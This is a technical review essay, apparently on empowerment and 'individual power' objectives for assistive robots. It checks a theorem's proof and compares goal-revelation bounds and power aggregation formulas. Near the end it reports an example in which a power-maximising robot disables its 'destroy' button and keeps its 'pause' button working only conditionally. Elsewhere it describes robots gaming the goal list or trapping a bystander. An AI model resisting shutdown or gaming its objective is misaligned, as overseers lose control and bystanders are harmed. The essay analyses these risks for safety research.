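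Rearranging the inequality gives J ≥ (e/β)√E. A robot that raised E would then raise the lower bound on the person's reward, without knowing what the person wants.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that people's rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so a randomly chosen person is as likely to care about one state as any other. It also assumes that the rewards average zero, so someone whose wishes don't affect what happens has a J of 0. (The printed formula for this has a misplaced bracket, but the intended meaning is clear from the text.) The theorem also requires every state to stay reachable and γ, which sets how far into the future the score extends, to be close to 1.

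These are strong assumptions for an assistant. If people care equally about every state, no switch is useless, so the theorem can't apply to the toggle board. If every state stays reachable, nobody can die and no door can stay locked for good, so the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible harms that people would most want a robot to prevent.

### Checking the proof

The proof starts from the limit where γ approaches 1 and the later state no longer depends on where the person is now. The later state still depends on the person's lasting habits, which depend on their reward, so an action helps predict that state only through what it shows about the reward. For example, someone who turns towards the garden today probably likes gardens, and so will probably be in the garden on some day next year. The mutual information between the action and the later state is therefore at most the mutual information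 between the action and the reward.

This step is sound because the inequality only requires that the reward account for the whole connection, even though Myers and colleagues draw the dependence as running from the action to the reward, which looks backwards. But in this limit, the score E measures only how much the person's behaviour reveals about their wishes, and no longer the direct effect of an action on the world.

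The next step limits how much information a person's actions can carry about their reward. This information is the entropy of the actions minus the entropy that remains once the reward is known. Suppose a person chooses among k options whose values differ by at most 1. According to the paper's lemma, the entropy of their choice is at least ln k − (β/e)² nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The lemma is correct, but its proof covers only the case where one option is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, which doesn't always give the lowest entropy. A different argument gives the slightly stronger bound ln k − β²/8.

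The proof then applies the lemma to a sequence of K actions, but incorrectly uses ln(K|A|) as the largest possible entropy of the sequence, where |A| is the number of actions available at each step. There are |A|^K possible sequences, so the largest entropy is K ln |A|. With five actions and three steps, the proof's formula gives 15 sequences instead of 125. Applying the lemma at each step repairs the proof, but raises the limit on the information to K(β/e)².

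The proof has a more serious problem where it brings in the reward. The lemma limits the information to (β/e)², and the proof then multiplies β/e by the person's expected reward, J, on the grounds that J is at most 1. Multiplying by a number below 1 tightens the limit, which nothing in the argument justifies. For example, suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two doors, and gets a reward of 1 for the right door and 0 for the wrong one. With β = 1, they choose correctly 73 per cent of the time, and their choice reveals 0.111 nats about which door they wanted. This is within the lemma's limit of 0.135 but above the proof's limit of (0.73/e)², or 0.072.

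The final step also fails. The proof compares the two sides in the limit and concludes that the inequality holds whenever γ is large enough. But both sides can go to zero, and then the limit doesn't determine which is larger when γ is close to 1. This happens with a lamp that a person turns on or off at every step. With γ = 0.99, each step counts for about a hundredth of the total reward, so a person with β = 1 has little to gain from any one choice and chooses almost at random. Their J is 0.0008, which makes the right-hand side 0.0003. Their choices still affect the lamp at the next step, so E is 0.005 nats and its square root is 0.07. The left-hand side is more than 200 times the right, and the ratio grows as γ gets closer to 1.

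If the rewards were all positive instead of averaging zero, the inequality would hold for the lamp when γ is close to 1. But J would be about 0.5 even for someone who pressed the buttons at random, so we couldn't use the inequality to tell whether the robot had helped.

A weaker result does hold for a single choice. By Jensen's inequality, the information in nats that the choice gives about the person's reward is at most β times what they gain over choosing at random. In the door example, the choice gives 0.111 nats and the person gains 0.23, so the bound holds. The result supports the intuition behind the theorem, because behaviour can reveal a person's wishes only if acting on those wishes gets them something. It does not show that a robot that maximises effective empowerment over a long period will increase anyone's reward.

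The guarantees from both the theorem and this weaker result shrink as β rises, so they are weakest for the people who are best at pursuing their goals. For a score of 0.01 nats, the theorem would guarantee a reward of 0.27 when β is 1, 0.027 when β is 10 and 0.0027 when β is 100. The weaker result guarantees gains of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The guarantees shrink because a very rational person acts on tiny differences in reward, so their behaviour can reveal a great deal even when their choices barely affect their reward.

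### Starting from goals instead

In their November 2026 paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, proving that if people can reach their goals well, the information measures must be high. Their setting has N possible goals. The person pursues one of them for a fixed number of steps, the robot doesn't know which, and an outside observer considers all N equally likely. No course of events can satisfy more than one goal.

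Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the course of events, or how much the observer would learn about the goal by watching what happens. Individual power measures attainment. If C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, then

individual power = log2 Σ over g of C(g)^ζ,

where ζ is at least 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

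floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

The floor is log2 N − h(p) − p log2(N − 1), where p = 1 − 2^(individual power)/N and h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. If p is above (N − 1)/N, the floor is zero.

For example, suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and each button delivers its drink nine times in ten and otherwise delivers nothing. With ζ = 1, individual power is log2(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, and p is 0.1, so the floor is 0.53 bits. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because an observer learns the person's goal whenever a drink arrives. If the person always presses the button for the drink they want, directed information and empowerment are also 0.9 bits.

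The inequality between the floor and goal revelation follows from having the observer guess that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually get what they want, this guess is usually right, so the events must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result about errors in guessing, gives a lower bound on that information.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The difference between them is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of experimenting or pressing buttons at random. Directed information can't exceed empowerment because empowerment is the maximum directed information over all possible behaviour, including the person's actual behaviour.

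### Why the guarantees run one way

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. On the toggle board, empowerment is 9 bits, but a person who tries to enter a blocked room and ignores the switches generates no directed information. Someone who tosses a coin to choose a drink, regardless of which one they want, generates 0.9 bits of directed information but reveals nothing about their goal.

Revealing a person's goal doesn't guarantee that they reach it either. Suppose somebody swaps the wires in the drinks machine, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Someone who wants tea now gets coffee nine times in ten, and someone who wants coffee gets tea. An observer who knows about the swap learns exactly as much about the person's goal as before.

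| Drinks machine | Goal revelation | Chance of getting the drink they want | Floor from individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Wires swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of goals, because mutual information doesn't depend on which label goes with which outcome. A robot that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to fix the wiring, and neither would one that maximised empowerment, which is 0.9 bits in both cases. The example assumes the person never adapts. In a real kitchen, they would soon press the other button and get what they wanted, so the damage is greatest when people can't learn an interface because it changes too often or they use it too rarely.

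Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) made the same point earlier about keyboards in *First Contact*. Shuffling the letters among the keys makes a keyboard much harder to use, but each key still types one letter, so the information from keypress to text is unchanged. To fix this, they add a term for how well the current state predicts the person's command, because they assume that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. The combined score equals the information that the command shares with the states before and after it, taken together.

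Across 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye trackers, this score correlated moderately with success at the task, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In a study of 12 people using a distorted mouse, participants reached their targets faster with an interface trained on the score for less than half an hour than with a random interface.

But the remedy doesn't solve the keyboard problem that motivated it. When each key types its own letter, the text identifies exactly which key the person pressed, so the combined score is the entropy of the keypresses, about 4.2 bits per letter for ordinary English. A confused person who hit the 26 letter keys at random would produce 4.7 bits per letter, so the confusing keyboard would score higher. Individual power avoids this problem because it measures whether people got what they were trying to get.

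### How closely the measures agree

To compare the measures in worlds not designed to separate them, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random states, in 1,000 groups of 50. In each state, the person has eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to produce the one they want.

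The inequalities held in every state. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. An observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so most of it remained. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty came from random outcomes, and only 0.14 bits arose because the same action was best for two different goals.

In 57.8 per cent of the groups of 50 states, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation. The state with the highest floor had the highest goal revelation in 41.8 per cent. If the scores were unrelated, their top states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement is much stronger than the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it. The disagreements were also mild, since the state with the highest floor had, on average, more goal revelation than 96 per cent of its group.

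However, these worlds favour agreement. They have no crossed wires, and every outcome is somebody's possible goal, so no switch is useless. Agreement also fell as the number of goals and actions grew. Empowerment therefore seems a fair guide in small worlds where people care about everything they can affect, but a real home is larger and contains things people can affect but don't care about.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that a company could compute from records of a deployed system. The calculation uses how often people achieved the goal they were pursuing and how many goals a typical course of events satisfies. With four goals, a success rate of 90 per cent and an average of one goal satisfied each time, the bound is 1.37 bits. They intend it for monitoring and warn against training a system on it. But a company with those records already knows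 the success rate, which more directly measures whether people are getting what they want. In the same example, the bound is still 0.42 bits when the success rate is zero, so it could mislead anyone who saw it without the success rate.

### Individual power

If guarantees start from attainment, the robot could maximise attainment directly. Heitzig and Potham proposed this in August 2026, using individual power as their measure. In their version, C(g) is 1 if the person has already reached the goal and 0 if events have ended without the person reaching it. Otherwise C(g) is γ_h times its expected value at the next step, so goals that take longer to reach count for less.

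They derive the formula from requirements that a measure of power should meet.

| Requirement | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The names of the goals don't matter, and making any goal more attainable increases power | Together with the next row, power depends on a sum over goals |
| A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher, and an unreachable goal adds nothing | Each goal contributes a separate term, which is zero if the goal is unreachable |
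| Moving attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The terms grow faster than C(g) does |
| Discounting every goal equally doesn't change the ranking | Each term is C(g)^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up | The logarithm |

The discounting rule for C(g) doesn't follow from the requirements, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one. With their suggested value of ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different prizes, has log2(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases, so a robot that maximizes individual power has more reason to make the results of people's choices reliable than one that maximizes empowerment.

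The requirement about moving attainability is the most questionable. With ζ = 2, raising a goal's probability from 80 to 90 per cent adds 0.17 to the sum, while raising it from 10 to 20 per cent adds only 0.03. The robot would therefore tend to help people with what they can nearly do already, but a disabled person might most want help with something they can hardly do at all.

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

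aggregate power = −log2 Σ over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power),

where ξ is above zero. The people with the least power dominate this sum. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate of 0, while a pair with 0 and 4 bits has −0.09, even though the second pair has more power in total. No gain to one of two people with 1 bit each can make up for the other losing their only bit. But if two others gain enough, the aggregate can still rise, and protecting someone against that requires a larger ξ.

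This aggregate protects a bystander more than adding up everyone's bits does, but not completely. Suppose freeing a trapped user raises the user from 0 bits to 3 but lowers a bystander from 2 to 0, because the robot can move the box only into the bystander's hallway. With ξ = 1, the aggregate rises from −0.32 to −0.17, so the robot frees the user and traps the bystander.

For power over time, the robot's objective is

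−log2 of the expected value of (Σ over u ≥ t of γ_r^(u−t) × 2^(−η × aggregate power at time u))^ρ.

A larger η makes the robot avoid periods when people have very little power, and a larger ρ makes it avoid uncertainty. The discount γ_r gives later moments less weight.

Both formulas add up penalties, so adding well-off people or more moments can lower the score. With ξ = 1, one person with 3 bits has an aggregate of 3, but two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate of 2. If we ignore the discount and set η and ρ to 1, four moments with an aggregate of 1 bit each score worse than two such moments. A designer should therefore use these formulas only to compare futures with the same people and the same length. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by reducing the number of people or ending events early. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, but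 this one could arise wherever a robot's actions affect who is alive.

### What individual power costs

To calculate C(g), the robot needs a model of how the person would behave if they had each goal, including goals they don't have. Small errors in this model can matter. Heitzig and Potham show that a robot choosing how many options to offer someone would pick about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), because people make more mistakes with longer menus. With ζ = 2, that is about six options if β is 2 and 19 if β is 3, so a robot that slightly overestimates how well someone copes with choices would offer them too many.

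The model may not even be meant to be accurate. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume that people expect the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this assumption because it gives the robot an incentive to make binding promises, which then raise people's power. This is a clever way to encourage transparency, but it means the formula partly measures the power of an imaginary person who has these expectations.

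The list of goals is also open to manipulation. If a person can achieve both goals on a list, "leave the house" and "read a book", their power is 1 bit. Locking the front door reduces it to zero. But if "read a book" is replaced by a hundred goals, each to read a particular book, locking the door reduces the person's power by only 0.014 bits. A robot that could influence how finely the list divides each activity could therefore make almost any restriction look harmless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising this kind of objective can game the choice of its own goals, and they leave the analysis to a companion paper.

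Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list of goals by making every possible state a goal. This removes one thing to manipulate, but the problem with the useless switches returns. If every final state of the toggle board is a goal and delays don't matter, individual power gives the same scores as empowerment, so the robot frees the switches and blocks the rooms.

A robot that maximizes a person's individual power won't necessarily let that person switch it off. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot controls whether its "pause" and "destroy" buttons work. It usually disables the "destroy" button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the "pause" button working only if the chance that the person presses it at any given step is below about one in eleven.

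### Choices that narrow a person's options

Achieving some goals reduces a person's options. Myers and colleagues consider this perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Their example is a family that has a child and gives up some holidays.

Suppose the family could visit sixteen holiday destinations without a child and four with one. If only the destinations count, having a child reduces their empowerment from 4 bits to 2. Adding the child to the list of goals and using individual power doesn't solve the problem. Before they decide, all seventeen goals are within reach, which gives 4.09 bits. After the birth, they have achieved one goal and can still reach four others, which gives 2.32 bits. With either measure, the robot scores highest if the family keeps the option of having a child and never uses it, much as Du and colleagues' copilot tended to hover rather than land.

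A defender could reply that the robot should preserve people's power instead of maximising it. Heitzig and Potham mention rules that forbid power from falling over time or below its starting level, but warn that such rules may be impossible to satisfy. A birth would break either rule if it lowered the family's power, so the robot would still have to prevent it. A better rule would compare the family's power with what it would be if the robot did nothing. The robot would then have no reason to obstruct them, but it also couldn't help them fill in adoption forms, because that would make the loss more likely. The designer could make an exception for losses that the family asks for, but the robot would then have to understand their requests.

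Another reply is that the horizon is too short. Over twenty years, a child brings friendships, activities and support that the holiday count leaves out, and the family's power might end up higher. This may well be true of many families, but the robot would have to forecast twenty years ahead. Some commitments also leave people with fewer options for life, and someone who enters a monastery may want exactly that. An assistant's respect for such a decision shouldn't depend on how many options it leaves the person.

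The most promising reply is to let the robot learn something about what the family wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by the robot's current beliefs. Suppose the robot assigns a 50 per cent probability to the family wanting a child and divides the rest equally among the sixteen holidays. If they have the child, the goals they have achieved or can still reach have a total weight of 0.5 + 4/32 = 0.625. If they don't, the total is 0.5, so the robot helps them have the child. It does so whenever the probability that they want one is above 43 per cent.

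The assistant is then no longer goal-agnostic, and it may again guess the user's goals wrongly. If the family actually wanted to travel, the same beliefs would lead the robot to push them towards having a child. Heitzig and Potham also suggest that a robot could learn and pursue its user's goals within a limit that protects everyone's combined power. A designer could apply that limit only to people other than the user, so that the family could give up its own options but the robot could not take away the neighbours'.
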